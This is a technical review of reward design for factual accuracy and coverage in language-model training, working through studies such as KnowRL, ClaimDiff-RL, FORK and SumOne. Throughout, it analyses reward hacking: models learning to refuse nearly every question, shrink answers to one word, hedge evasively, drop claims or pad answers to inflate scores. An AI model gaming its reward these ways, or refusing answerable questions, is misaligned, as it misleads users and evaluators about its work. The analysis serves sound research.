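Under KnowRL's reward, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the model is less than two-thirds sure of its answer. Ren and colleagues tested the method on 300 hard factual questions from SimpleQA. For one 7-billion-parameter model, wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% while refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. These rates imply five correct answers both before and after training. The model learned to refuse more of the questions it would have got wrong, which is useful, but it didn't get better at answering.

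Training can push refusals much further. In four of the five KnowRL runs that Amatya and colleagues tried, the model refused 97% to 100% of questions by the last fifth of training, and its average output fell from 344 tokens to 89. The fifth run, which combined preliminary fine-tuning with the learning rate given in the KnowRL paper, refused only 0.2%. The released code sets the learning rate ten times higher, and at that rate the model refused nearly every question even with preliminary fine-tuning. The researchers also fixed an error in how the code passed reasoning to the fact checker, but the model still refused nearly every question.

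The reported score can hide such a collapse because it leaves out refusals. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the released KnowRL model scored 5.71%, compared with 2.00% for its base model, even though correct answers fell from nine to two. The score rose because refusals increased from 10.2% to 93.0%, leaving only 35 attempted questions.

Penalizing refusals creates the opposite problem. When Ren and colleagues scored a refusal at −1, the same as a wrong answer, refusals rose early in training and then fell as the model learned to guess. The share of its answers that were wrong on a Chinese version of SimpleQA rose from 68.3% before training to 84.3% after.

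### One-word answers

FAITH produced the shortest answers in the comparison. The average biography fell from 274 words to 3, and many answers to other requests were a single word. The model almost never refused to answer, but on Alpaca-Fact most of its answers contained no verifiable claim.

Amatya and colleagues attribute most of this to the fine-tuning data, which pairs questions with short reference answers. Biographies had already shrunk to 3 words after fine-tuning and stayed that length during reinforcement learning. The reward may have helped keep them short, because it can give credit to a fragment of the correct answer. A developer could tell whether the training examples or the reward caused the problem by measuring the length and content of answers after each stage.

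## Hedged and vague wording

Counting words or claims would reveal FAITH's one-word answers but can miss a model that keeps its claims and weakens their wording. Weak wording is harder to judge because some of it is correct.

Apart from generalisations such as "a structural fault", a summary of the bridge story could contain two kinds of hedge. An evasive hedge, such as "the bridge may have cracks", weakens something the source states plainly. A warranted hedge keeps uncertainty already in the source. In the story, the council expects repairs to take five months, so a summary should keep the word "expects", because "repairs will take five months" would overstate the source.

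Little of the evidence on hedging comes from summarization. Roit and colleagues found 13 generalizations among 60 changed summaries, but these were cases of broader wording, not hedging. Ramprasad and Wallace tested how scorers respond to qualifying phrases, but did not train a model. The main training experiment described below used image captions, and most of the work on calibrated wording concerns questions that models answer from memory.

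### How extractors treat hedged sentences

Like vaguer wording, a hedge can raise precision. If the extraction program keeps the hedge, the claim is easier to support. If the program classifies the sentence as too speculative to check, the claim isn't counted. Hedging fails to raise precision only when the program removes the hedge and passes on the plain claim.

Published extraction instructions differ in how they treat hedges. *CREDENCE* (2026) instructs its extractor to keep the original modality, meaning words such as "may" that show how certain a statement is. Its automatic check looks for reporting verbs such as "estimated" and "alleged", so it would probably miss a dropped "may". *FactReasoner* (2025) has no rule on hedges but tells the extractor to reuse the text's words where possible, which favours keeping hedges.

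Other instructions would remove some hedged sentences. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) excludes speculation unless the text attributes it to someone. It would drop "repairs could take five months" but keep "the council says repairs could take five months" as a claim about what the council said. *TriQua* (2026) extracts only specific claims that a fact-checker could verify. According to Song and colleagues, VeriScore ignores advice, fiction and opinion, but a hedged fact is none of these. In such cases, whether the hedged claim is extracted depends on how the extracting model interprets the instructions.

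A more accurate extractor won't remove the advantage a model gets from hedging. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that extracted claims must be true whenever the original text is true. Removing "may" breaks that rule, so a good extractor keeps the hedge, and the reward has to deal with hedging some other way. A developer can see how large the advantage is by running twenty hedged sentences through the extractor and reading the output.

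Models do learn to exploit this kind of weakness. *CoRe* (2026), which is unrelated to the Core filter, describes a model trained to rewrite video-search queries. The relevance scorer gave slightly higher scores to queries that shared words with more of the videos users had clicked on. The model therefore learned to add clauses naming several things the user might want, which is equivalent to answering a question with "A or B".

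### Image captions under a holistic judge

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) measured both omission and hedging in models trained to write long image captions. The image serves as the source document, and a hallucination is a claim that contradicts the image. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct on captions written by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 10,000 images. For each image, the model wrote eight captions and learned from their relative scores.

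In the comparison runs, Gemini acted as a judge and gave each caption a single holistic score from 0 to 10. One version of the judge received a reference caption, and the other received only the image. Both were instructed to consider coverage, penalize hedging where the image was clear, penalize hallucination more than omission, and not reward length for its own sake.

Hallucinations fell quickly under both judges, but missing facts rose and captions became much shorter. Both side effects were stronger without the reference caption. The paper shows these trends only as curves, but it reports exact figures for a public captioning benchmark. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine correctness with coverage.

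| Training | All categories | Number of objects | Text in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.5 | 44.1 | 95.4 |
| Holistic judge with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 | 93.8 |
| Holistic judge without reference | 65.8 | 31.1 | 91.5 |
| Claim differences, relative | 71.5 | 49.8 | 95.4 |
| Claim differences, actor-only | 69.3 | 45.6 | 93.0 |

The score for counting objects fell by 13 points without a reference. The model evidently still gained by writing less, despite instructions to value coverage. This fits Fox and colleagues' finding that judges often overlook missing facts, since a judge can't penalize an omission it doesn't notice.

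### A reward built from differences

The last two rows of the table use the method that *ClaimDiff-RL* proposes. The judge compares the model's caption with a reference caption, also written by Gemini, and lists the concrete differences. It then checks each difference against the image and records errors in either caption, so the reference can lose a comparison too. The severity of an error is 1 for style errors, 1.25 for omissions and incomplete details, and 1.6 for false claims.

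If D is the number of differences, the two versions of the reward are:

> relative reward = 1/2 − 1/2 × (model's weighted errors − reference's weighted errors) / (1.6 × D)
>
> actor-only reward = 1 − model's weighted errors / (1.6 × D)

The fraction in the relative reward can't go below −1 or above 1. Suppose the judge finds four differences between the model's caption of a café and the reference caption. The model's caption gives the wrong number of chairs (1.6 points) and omits the menu board (1.25 points), while the reference gets the colour of the awning wrong (1.6 points). The fourth difference involves no error. The model's caption has 2.85 points of error and the reference has 1.6, so the model's relative reward is 0.40 and its actor-only reward is 0.55.

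A caption so vague that it conflicts with nothing might produce no differences. The actor-only reward would then have no errors to subtract, and treating that as a perfect score would make vagueness the best strategy. The researchers therefore give a caption a fixed neutral reward when the number of differences, D, is zero. However, a vague caption still gets an actor-only reward of 1 if the judge finds one harmless difference and overlooks the omissions.

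The weights determine how readily the model should guess. If the reference mentions a fact, the penalty is 1.25 for omitting it and 1.6 for getting it wrong. Ignoring any change in D, guessing has the lower expected penalty when the chance of being right is above 1 − 1.25/1.6, or about 22%. The researchers tried three sets of weights with the relative reward and counted errors per caption on 160 images with human-written captions.

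| Weights (style, omission, false claim) | Break-even chance | Hallucinations | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0% | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 22% | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 25% | 1.32 | 0.92 |

The results follow the order that the break-even values predict. With equal weights, a wrong guess carried no larger penalty than an omission, and the model hallucinated the most and left out the fewest facts.

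These counts come from Gemini, which also wrote the reference captions for training and served as the judge. Three human experts checked about 300 of its labels and agreed with 87% of them. GPT-5.2's judgments correlated less with Gemini's on missing facts (0.33) than on hallucinations (0.54). Without the human caption, the average number of missing facts Gemini found in the same captions fell from 0.80 to 0.44.

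### The penalty on hedging

*ClaimDiff-RL* discourages hedging in two ways. The judge's instructions treat "possibly A" or "A or B" as an error if the image clearly settles the matter, but allow it if the image is ambiguous. A separate program then counts hedges and lowers the reward:

> final reward = R × exp(−c × max(0, n_amb − n_free))

Here n_amb is the number of hedges and n_free is the number allowed in a caption without penalty, one for every full 90 words. The researchers set c to 0.1 without tuning it. The program's word list includes "possibly", "might be", "appears", "about" and "hard to tell", along with alternatives such as "red or brown".

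Suppose the café caption has 200 words and five hedges. Two carry no penalty, and the other three give a multiplier of exp(−0.3), or 0.74. This lowers the caption's relative reward from 0.40 to 0.30.

The penalty alone wouldn't always stop hedging from raising the reward. If the model had written "possibly six chairs" and the judge had accepted it, the relative reward would have risen from 0.40 to 0.53 before the penalty. If this were the caption's only hedge beyond the free allowance, the multiplier would be 0.905 and the final reward would still rise, to 0.48. When R is 0.5, hiding one false claim this way raises the reward unless the judge finds ten or more differences. With fewer differences, preventing this depends mostly on the judge's own rule.

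The researchers did test the effect of removing the penalty. The table shows the relative reward with its default weights.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges per 100 words | 1.75 | 0.89 |
| Hallucinations per caption | 1.60 | 1.52 |
| Missing facts per caption | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model's errors minus reference's errors | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The penalty halved the rate of hedging. It applies only above one hedge per 90 words, or about 1.1 per 100, and the trained model ended up just below that level. The other changes are small and mixed, and the paper gives only one result per setting. The last row, measured on 3,000 other images, suggests that the captions became slightly worse relative to the reference.

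The lower hedge rate doesn't show that the captions became more informative. The model may have replaced "possibly six chairs" with the correct number, with a wrong one, or with nothing. It may also have learned hedges that aren't on the list, a risk the researchers acknowledge. A developer would need to compare hedged claims before and after training, as in the retention audit.

### How a penalty can teach false confidence

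A word counter can't distinguish justified hedges from unjustified ones. The counter in *ClaimDiff-RL* is designed to count "a man or a woman" as a hedge even when both are equally plausible, although the judge's instructions allow uncertainty in that case. Once hedges exceed the number allowed without penalty, the model therefore loses reward for an honest description and may do better by guessing.

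Summaries face the same problem when the source is uncertain. If inspectors said rust may have caused the cracks, a summary should keep "may". A model penalized for that word could drop it and say that rust caused the cracks, and the faithfulness scorer might not catch the error. A penalty on hedging is therefore safest when the scorer reliably rejects overstatement.

Judges can create this pressure without any explicit penalty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested language-model judges, including GPT-4o, on answers with phrases that express confidence or doubt. All the judges were biased against these phrases, especially those expressing doubt. The researchers conclude that the judges didn't base their verdicts on correctness alone. A model trained on such a judge's verdicts could learn to sound certain.

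An alternative is to reward accurate statements of uncertainty. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to include statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance of...". The reward depended on whether a reader of the text could give well-calibrated answers to related questions. Answers are well calibrated if, for example, those given with 30% confidence are right about 30% of the time. The trained model was much better calibrated than models trained for factuality, with comparable accuracy.

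That accuracy result matters because calibration alone doesn't guarantee useful detail. A forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every day can be well calibrated without helping anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. If a calibration score were used to reward summaries, the reward would also need to measure how much readers learn.

*LoVeC* (2025) trains models to attach a confidence score to each sentence. The reward doesn't penalize hallucination itself, but the model should give a hallucinated sentence a low score. This removes the incentive to make the sentence vague. However, false sentences stay in the text, and readers have to notice the scores next to them. The method may suit a system that filters out low-scoring sentences before anyone reads them, but it would suit news summaries poorly.

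### What less specific answers give up

Some methods edit an answer after the model has written it. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split an answer into claims and delete those with low confidence. They set the cutoff using answers whose errors are known, so that a chosen share of future answers, such as 90%, should contain no false claims. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) builds on this method and also requires the remaining claims to be coherent. In both cases, the reader loses everything in a deleted claim.

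Jiang, Liu and Van Durme make doubtful claims less specific instead of deleting them. They ask a model the same question 100 times and group the answers. Starting from the most common answer, they add similar ones and write a claim broad enough to cover them all. If the most common answer to a question about Brexit is 2020, for example, they add 2019 before 2016. They use a calibration set to determine how many answers the claim must cover to reach a target accuracy.

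They also trained a smaller model to rewrite claims this way. When asked for more confidence, it changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to a claim that gives only the year. At a still higher confidence level, it wrote that his birthday "is not a typical or common birthdate", which is almost uninformative. In the published example, it left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every level.

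Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measured how much information such rewriting loses. In their method, a model rates its confidence in each claim and writes increasingly vague versions of the doubtful ones. It keeps the most specific version that passes a confidence threshold, or deletes the claim if none does.

They measure the information in a claim by how few things it could describe:

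> information = 1 − log(number of things that fit the claim) / log(number of things of that type)

Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.35 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. Replacing London with England loses about 30% of the information, while deleting the claim loses all of it.

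Across five models, rewriting left fewer unsupported claims than deletion did for the same amount of retained information. Averaged over retention levels, the error rate was 21% lower on biographies and 13% lower on LongFact. When a model was instead told to match its level of detail to its confidence while writing, its rate of unsupported claims on biographies was 12 points higher than with the full method at equal retention.

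Rewriting an answer to reduce unsupported claims can also remove much of its detail. In one answer, about the 1967 Marburg virus outbreak, rewriting cut the share of unsupported claims from 26% to 14% and kept 83% of the information. In another, about the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign, rewriting cut the share from 55% to 35% and kept 67% of the information. A stricter threshold cut the share to 26% but kept only 49% of the information.

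The rewritten Ice Bucket answers also carry a risk that neither percentage measures. The original answer said the campaign raised $115 million in eight weeks and an additional $2.8 million during the 2010s. The rewritten answers dropped the first figure and kept the second, so a reader could mistake $2.8 million for the total. Like Core, the information measure reflects how distinctive a claim is, not how much it matters to the reader.

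Goren and colleagues also had a language model compare 100 rewritten answers with the originals, taking the majority verdict of three passes. The rewritten answer won 58 times and lost 21, with 21 ties. It won 55 of 80 comparisons and lost 9 for the other four models, but won only 3 of 20 and lost 12 for GPT-5.2, the strongest model. In many of GPT-5.2's losses, the original was about as accurate as the rewrite and more specific or complete. Making answers less specific is therefore most useful for a model that makes many errors, and a threshold chosen for a weak model may be wrong for a better one.

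Goren and colleagues note that summarization would need its own measures of error and retained information. If a summarizer is unsure how long the repairs will take, the better correction is to copy "five months" from the article.

### A test for warranted and evasive hedges

For summaries, a checker can compare each hedged claim with the source twice, once with the hedge and once without it. The hedge is evasive if the source supports the plain version, and warranted if the source supports only the hedged version. If the source supports neither, the claim should be removed. The table shows this test applied to the bridge story.

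| Source | Summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors found cracks | The bridge may have cracks | Evasive hedge |
| The council expects repairs to take five months | Repairs are expected to take five months | Warranted hedge |
| The council expects repairs to take five months | Repairs will take five months | False confidence |
| No mention of a lorry | A lorry may have struck the bridge | Unsupported claim |

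When a summary says something may be true, the checker must require evidence for that possibility. Otherwise it might accept the claim about the lorry, since nothing in the article rules it out. To find false confidence, the checker must take each uncertain statement in the source and compare it with the matching claim in the summary. For generalisations, the checker can put the source's detail back and assess whether the reader needed it. For example, a commuter needs the detail "five months" but may not need the number of damaged girders.

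When a model answers from memory, there is no source to compare the answer with, so the developer has to check the model's hedges against how often its claims turn out to be true. The model is hedging too much if claims it marks "possibly" are true 95% of the time, and too little if claims it states without a hedge are often false.

Paired sources can show whether a summarizer hedges in the right places. A developer takes 100 articles and makes a copy of each in which one plain fact becomes uncertain, for example by changing "found cracks" to "suspect there are cracks". A good summarizer might hedge that fact in 95 of the uncertain versions and 3 of the plain ones. A model that hedges it in 60 of the uncertain versions and 55 of the plain ones is hedging with little regard to the source. If a penalty reduces those numbers to 10 and 2, it has removed most of the unnecessary hedges, but the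 model now states the uncertain fact as certain, or omits it, in 90 of the 100 uncertain versions.

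## Paying for salience and coverage

Penalising hedges can stop a model from weakening its claims, but not from dropping them. A reward can detect dropped claims only if the summary is compared with something outside it. The choice of comparison determines what the developer must supply before training and which omissions the reward can detect.

| Standard of comparison | What the developer supplies | What the reward can miss |
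|---|---|---|
| A reference summary | A good summary of every training document | Important content that the reference also omits |
| The starting model's answer | One stored answer for each prompt | Content the starting model never mentioned |
| A target number of claims, K | A value of K that suits the documents | Whether the claims are the important ones |
| A list of key facts or requirements | A list for every document, usually with weights | Important content missing from the list |
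| Hidden passages of the source | A model to reconstruct them and a judge | Which passages matter to the reader |

### A salience reward from 2018

Rewards that combine faithfulness with salience (including what matters most) are older than large language models. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) trained a small neural summarizer on CNN/DM with one reward for faithfulness and another for salience.

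Their salience reward, ROUGESal, modifies ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with the reference in the same order. Ordinary ROUGE-L gives every word equal weight, so "the" counts as much as "Tuesday". ROUGESal weights each word by the estimated probability that it carries important information. To estimate this, Pasunuru and Bansal trained a second network on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which people marked the words that answer each question, and treated the marked words as the important ones. In the bridge story, "five months" answers an obvious question, but "meanwhile" doesn't.

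The entailment reward is the average score of the summary's sentences. Very short sentences got misleadingly high scores, so Pasunuru and Bansal multiplied the average by the summary's length divided by the reference's length. A summary half as long as the reference therefore gets half the average.

This correction goes too far, because nothing caps the ratio at 1. Suppose a three-sentence summary is as long as the reference and each sentence scores 0.9, giving a reward of 0.9. Adding three equally long sentences that score only 0.2 lowers the average to 0.55 but raises the length ratio to 2, so the reward rises to 1.1. With sentences of equal length, any sentence that scores above zero raises the reward. The training set-up probably limited the damage, since it used only 5,000 articles and allowed at most 100 tokens per summary. A developer who borrows the idea should cap the ratio.

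The scorer also compared each sentence with the reference summary instead of the article. Pasunuru and Bansal reasoned that the article entails the reference, so whatever follows from the reference also follows from the article. Using the full article worked less well, most likely because their entailment classifier was trained on short texts. As a result, true details missing from the reference count as unsupported, and errors in the reference count as supported. That would be a serious problem on XSum, where Maynez and colleagues found most references unfaithful. Current judge models can read the whole source, so this shortcut is no longer necessary.

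Pasunuru and Bansal alternated the two rewards, using the salience reward for one mini-batch (a small group of training examples) and the entailment reward for the next. With this method, the developer does not have to choose weights, but over many batches it works much like adding the rewards with equal weights, so their relative scales can still matter.

The table gives the main results on CNN/DM. METEOR also measures overlap with the reference, weighting recall more than precision.

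| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.41 | 36.07 | 18.27 |
| Ordinary ROUGE-L | 39.99 | 36.66 | 18.93 |
| Entailment | 39.53 | 36.44 | 20.15 |
| Salience | 40.36 | 37.00 | 19.84 |
| Salience and entailment | 40.43 | 37.10 | 20.02 |

Most of the gain in ROUGE came from salience, and adding entailment changed little. Entailment alone barely raised ROUGE-1 but gave the highest METEOR score. The length factor may explain this if it made summaries longer, since longer summaries tend to have higher recall. But the paper reports neither the lengths nor a run without the factor, so the factor's contribution is unknown.

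Pasunuru and Bansal also checked the salience reward against the fill-in-the-blank questions that come with CNN/DM, treating the missing words as important information. The summaries' match with these words was 59.4% before reinforcement training, 60.7% after training on ordinary ROUGE-L, and 64.7% after training on the salience reward. The reward never used these questions, so this result is better evidence for it than a higher ROUGE score.

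Raters compared summaries of 100 articles for relevance, preferring the combined model's 55 times and an earlier, similar model's 34 times, with 11 ties. The instructions defined relevance as including important information, being correct and avoiding repetition, so the result doesn't measure coverage alone. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the new rewards, because the comparison was with the earlier model, not with the same model trained on ordinary ROUGE-L.

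### Comparing answers with the starting model's

Reference summaries are expensive, but every developer already has the starting model. The December 2025 study *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* tested two rewards that use the starting model's answers as the standard. The researchers trained two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, partly on questions about long documents. An answer earned 1 if the evidence supported every claim and 0 otherwise. They report that models commonly learned to avoid errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers.

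Their main defence is a penalty for low information density, which doesn't involve the starting model. A judge rates each answer 0 if it is rich and comprehensive, 0.5 if it adds some relevant information, and 1 if it gives only what the question needs. The reward falls by 0.2 times this rating, so a fully supported answer gets a reward of 1.0 if it is rich and 0.8 if it is bare.

Extra detail raises the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of a fully supported answer by less than 20 percentage points. Suppose the bare answer is certain to be fully supported, and each further claim has a 90% chance of support. Adding two claims lowers the chance of full support to 81%, which is just worthwhile if the judge then rates the answer as rich. Adding three lowers it to 73%, which is too low to be worthwhile.

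The penalty didn't prevent a large loss of content. On FACTS Grounding, MiMo-7B's answers shrank from 14.2 claims to 5.4, while precision rose from 85.2% to 94.0%. Multiplying claims by precision shows that supported claims fell from 12.1 to 5.1 and unsupported claims from 2.1 to 0.3. The model lost almost four supported claims for each unsupported one it removed. For Qwen3-4B, the ratio was about three to one. The reward depended mainly on whether an answer contained any unsupported claims, and the share of MiMo-7B's answers with none more than doubled, from 35.0% to 79.4%. The counts don't measure importance, so some of the lost claims may have been trivial.

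In the first alternative, a judge was instructed to choose between the new answer and the starting model's by information density, regardless of accuracy. This didn't meaningfully increase the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the starting model's long answers contained so many errors that the judge kept choosing the shorter, more accurate new ones despite its instructions.

The second alternative scored each new answer from 0 to 1 by dividing its number of claims by the number in the starting model's answer. Answers became longer, but accuracy was the lowest of the three approaches on all three long-answer benchmarks. This is largely because the formula counts every claim, whether or not it is supported. If the starting answer had 20 claims and 12 were supported, the new answer needs 20 claims for full marks, whether they are true or false.

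A developer could instead reward the share of the starting model's supported claims that the new answer keeps. This would use the retention audit as a reward and require matching claims for every sampled answer. The audit would then no longer be an independent check, so the developer would need to evaluate the result with a different measure, such as coverage of key facts taken from the source.

### Setting a target number of claims

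F1@K requires a value for K but no stored answers. In FactAlign, Huang and Chen set K to 100 and labelled an answer desirable if its F1@100 was above 0.75. They labelled a sentence desirable only if the evidence supported every claim in it.

Under their published formula, an answer without errors needs more than 60 claims to pass, which strongly discourages brevity. An answer with 100 or more claims passes if over 60% of them are supported. Because such an answer can pass with many errors, the sentence labels have to keep errors down.

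The results fit this account. Gemma-2B went from 66.8 claims per answer to 135.1, while its precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. Supported claims therefore roughly doubled, from about 52 to 108 per answer, but unsupported claims also rose, from about 15 to 28. Llama-3 8B already wrote 121.5 claims per answer, so it had less to gain from length. It added 11 claims, and its precision rose from 71.9% to 78.5%. The test prompts asked for as many details as possible, which suited a reward for long answers.

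In a shorter version of the Gemma training, removing the sentence labels lowered precision from 78.4% to 73.3%. Removing the general-purpose preference data lowered it further, to 65.7%, and the model often repeated itself. Repetition is one way to exploit F1@K, and the preference data seems to have helped limit it.

Huang and Chen also labelled some training answers by precision and others by recall. Changing the mix moved the model along a curve between high precision and high recall. A developer can therefore set the balance through the training data instead of a weight in the reward.

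Because a fixed K suits some documents badly, a reward can instead measure recall against claims extracted from each source. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one such reward, which Jhaveri and colleagues proposed in 2025 for clinical notes. It is the F1 score of precision, which checks the note's claims against the consultation, and recall, which checks whether the note includes the claims extracted from the consultation. Unless the extraction step filters out small talk, a remark about the weather could count as much toward recall as a drug allergy.

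Ryu and colleagues also describe a 2026 reward for video captions that gives reduced credit for supported details missing from the reference and limits how much those details can add to recall. This lets captions include details the reference left out without greatly rewarding filler.

### Reconstructing the source from the summary

Another way to detect missing content is to hide part of the source and test whether a reader of the summary can recover it. *SumOne* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to train a two-billion-parameter summarizer for AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks by searching the web or editing code. An agent's record of past steps eventually becomes too long to reread, so the summarizer replaces the older part with a short text.

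For each training example, they divided the older record into blocks of about 512 tokens and hid half of them at random. A second model, which didn't change during training, read the summary and the remaining blocks and tried to rewrite the hidden ones. A judge compared each attempt with the original. Recall was the share of the hidden content that the attempt recovered, and precision was the share of the attempt that the original supported. The reward was:

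> average over hidden blocks of (recall + precision) − 0.1 × summary length / maximum length

The last term keeps the summarizer from copying the whole record. No one has to write reference summaries or decide what is important, but every sampled summary requires a reconstruction and a judgement.

Zhang and colleagues compared this reward with a simpler one in which a judge rated the summary directly. They kept the starting model, training data and length penalty the same. The first two columns show how well an agent performed when it relied on the summaries, and the third shows scores on questions about long conversations.

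| Summarizer | Web research | Software repair | Questions about conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Trained on a direct judge score | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Trained on reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| No summary, full record kept | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

Training with the direct judge made the summarizer worse at preserving conversations, though it helped on the other two tasks. This fits the evidence that judges often miss omissions. Training with reconstruction did better on all three tasks, but the summaries still lost a great deal from the conversations, where the full record scored 0.77.

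The method has two weaknesses for ordinary summarization. First, it chooses blocks at random, so all content counts equally. In the bridge story, the opening date would count as much as the closure. That suits an agent that can't predict which detail it will need, but a news summary has to be selective. Second, the precision term measures the accuracy of the reconstruction rather than the summary, so a false statement in the summary lowers the reward only if it makes the second model reconstruct a hidden block incorrectly. The reward therefore needs a separate faithfulness check.

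### Coverage without precision

A reward for coverage alone has the opposite problem to a reward for precision, because adding almost anything might help and the reward penalizes nothing. Ryu and colleagues measured this with rubrics, which are lists of weighted requirements for an answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, and the reward was the weighted share of requirements met. Roughly nine in ten requirements in the dataset are met by including something, and very few prohibit anything.

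Their alternative, FORK, combines coverage with a strict form of precision, in which a sentence counts only if it is both correct and necessary. FORK judges necessity by dividing one credit for each requirement among the sentences that address it. If three sentences all report the bridge closure, each receives a third of a credit, while one sentence that gives both the repair time and the cost could receive two. A judge model sets the minimum credit a sentence needs to count as necessary.

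The table shows results on held-out medical questions. The preference column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.4 preferred the answer to the base model's.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Preferred | Length (base model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Coverage with two general quality requirements | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
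| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
| FORK, F1 of coverage and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

The coverage-only model met more requirements, but its answers were almost four times as long, and GPT-5.4 nearly always preferred the originals. The third row shows that telling the judge to value quality isn't enough. Ryu and colleagues added requirements that every part of the answer be necessary and every claim correct, but these were only two items on a longer list, so the model could fail both and still score well.

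Compared with the coverage-only reward, FORK gave up some coverage but more than doubled precision. A version with slightly more weight on coverage did better than FORK, with 35.8% coverage and 49.0% precision. It met as many requirements as the coverage-only model, with answers less than half as long. The coverage-only reward had milder side effects on science questions, where answers grew to 1.7 times their original length and GPT-5.4 preferred them 38.6% of the time.

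Automatic judges produced all of these figures, and no human ratings confirmed them. The judge used in training was also less reliable on necessity (a correlation of 0.53 with the majority verdict of three stronger models) than on correctness (0.70). The credit system still helped identify sentences that could be cut. When Ryu and colleagues deleted sentences from 40 answers, starting with those the system rated unnecessary, coverage hardly fell until 40% of the sentences were gone.

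Coverage rewards can also encourage models to invent details in summaries. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) reward a running summary for making the correct answers to later questions easier to predict. They argue that this reward alone would let a model write plausible text that fits the expected answers but has no basis in the source. If most bridge repairs in the training data took about five months, for example, a summarizer could earn reward by writing "five months" whatever the article reported. They therefore add a second term that rewards the summary for depending on the text it condenses.

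Necessity checks take a lot of compute, and a penalty that takes less can deal with plain repetition. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small models to reason about a supplied text before answering, with a reward of 1 for each reasoning sentence the text supported and −1 for each one it didn't. The models learned to write faithful sentences that added nothing, so the researchers introduced an information-gain penalty. If a supported sentence is very similar to an earlier one, its reward falls by 0.2, and by another 0.2 each time the model returns to the same earlier sentence. The penalty can't reduce a supported sentence's reward below zero.

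Removing the penalty lowered the share of faithful answers from 79.8% to 77.9% for one model, averaged over five benchmarks, and lowered answer accuracy from 62.3% to 61.1%. Both differences are small, though each is larger than the standard deviation across five training runs. Removing a separate penalty on repeated phrases had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 54.7%. Neither penalty would catch a new but trivial sentence, such as one saying that the bridge has girders, and neither can detect an omission, so they are useful alongside a coverage reward but can't replace it.

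### Adding, multiplying and gating

How a developer combines the precision and coverage scores matters as much as the scores themselves. The table applies five rules for combining them to invented summaries of the bridge story, again with five important facts. The first gate gives a summary its precision score only if coverage is at least 0.6. The second gives it its coverage score only if precision is at least 0.9.

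| Summary | Precision | Coverage | Average | Product | F1 | Coverage gate | Precision gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trivial truths | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Closure only | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Three facts, no errors | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Four facts, one error | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
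| Five facts, five errors | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Averaging lets a high score on one measure make up for a very low score on the other, so a summary of two trivial truths scores 0.50. Unequal weights can make this worse. With 0.9 on precision and 0.1 on coverage, the trivial summary scores 0.90 and the one with four facts and one error scores 0.80. The small bonuses for detail and relevance that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added to precision carry this risk.

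Multiplication and F1 both give the trivial summary a score of zero. They rank these five summaries in the same order, but they differ in how strongly they push a model to say more. If a summary contains only the closure, which has a 98% chance of being supported, adding a second important fact raises the expected average only if that fact's chance of being supported is above 0.70. The threshold is 0.33 for the product, assuming the claims are independent, and 0.16 for F1. For the fifth fact in the earlier five-claim example, the thresholds are almost the same, at 0.44 for the average, 0.40 for the product and 0.39 for F1. The choice of rule therefore matters most when a model has already become too brief, and averaging gives such a model the least incentive to add facts.

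Ryu and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. When they trained on the average of precision and coverage instead of F1, coverage fell from 32.5% to 26.2%, while precision rose only from 53.2% to 55.3%.

Gates produce sharper incentives. The coverage gate gives its highest reward to the summary with three facts and no errors, since coverage above the threshold earns no extra reward. A model trained on it will tend to report the three safest facts and stop. A precision gate suits uses where an error is worse than an omission, but it is strict on short summaries, because one error brings precision below 0.9 unless the text has at least ten claims. If errors put every sampled summary below the threshold, they all score zero, and the reward gives the algorithm no basis for ranking them.

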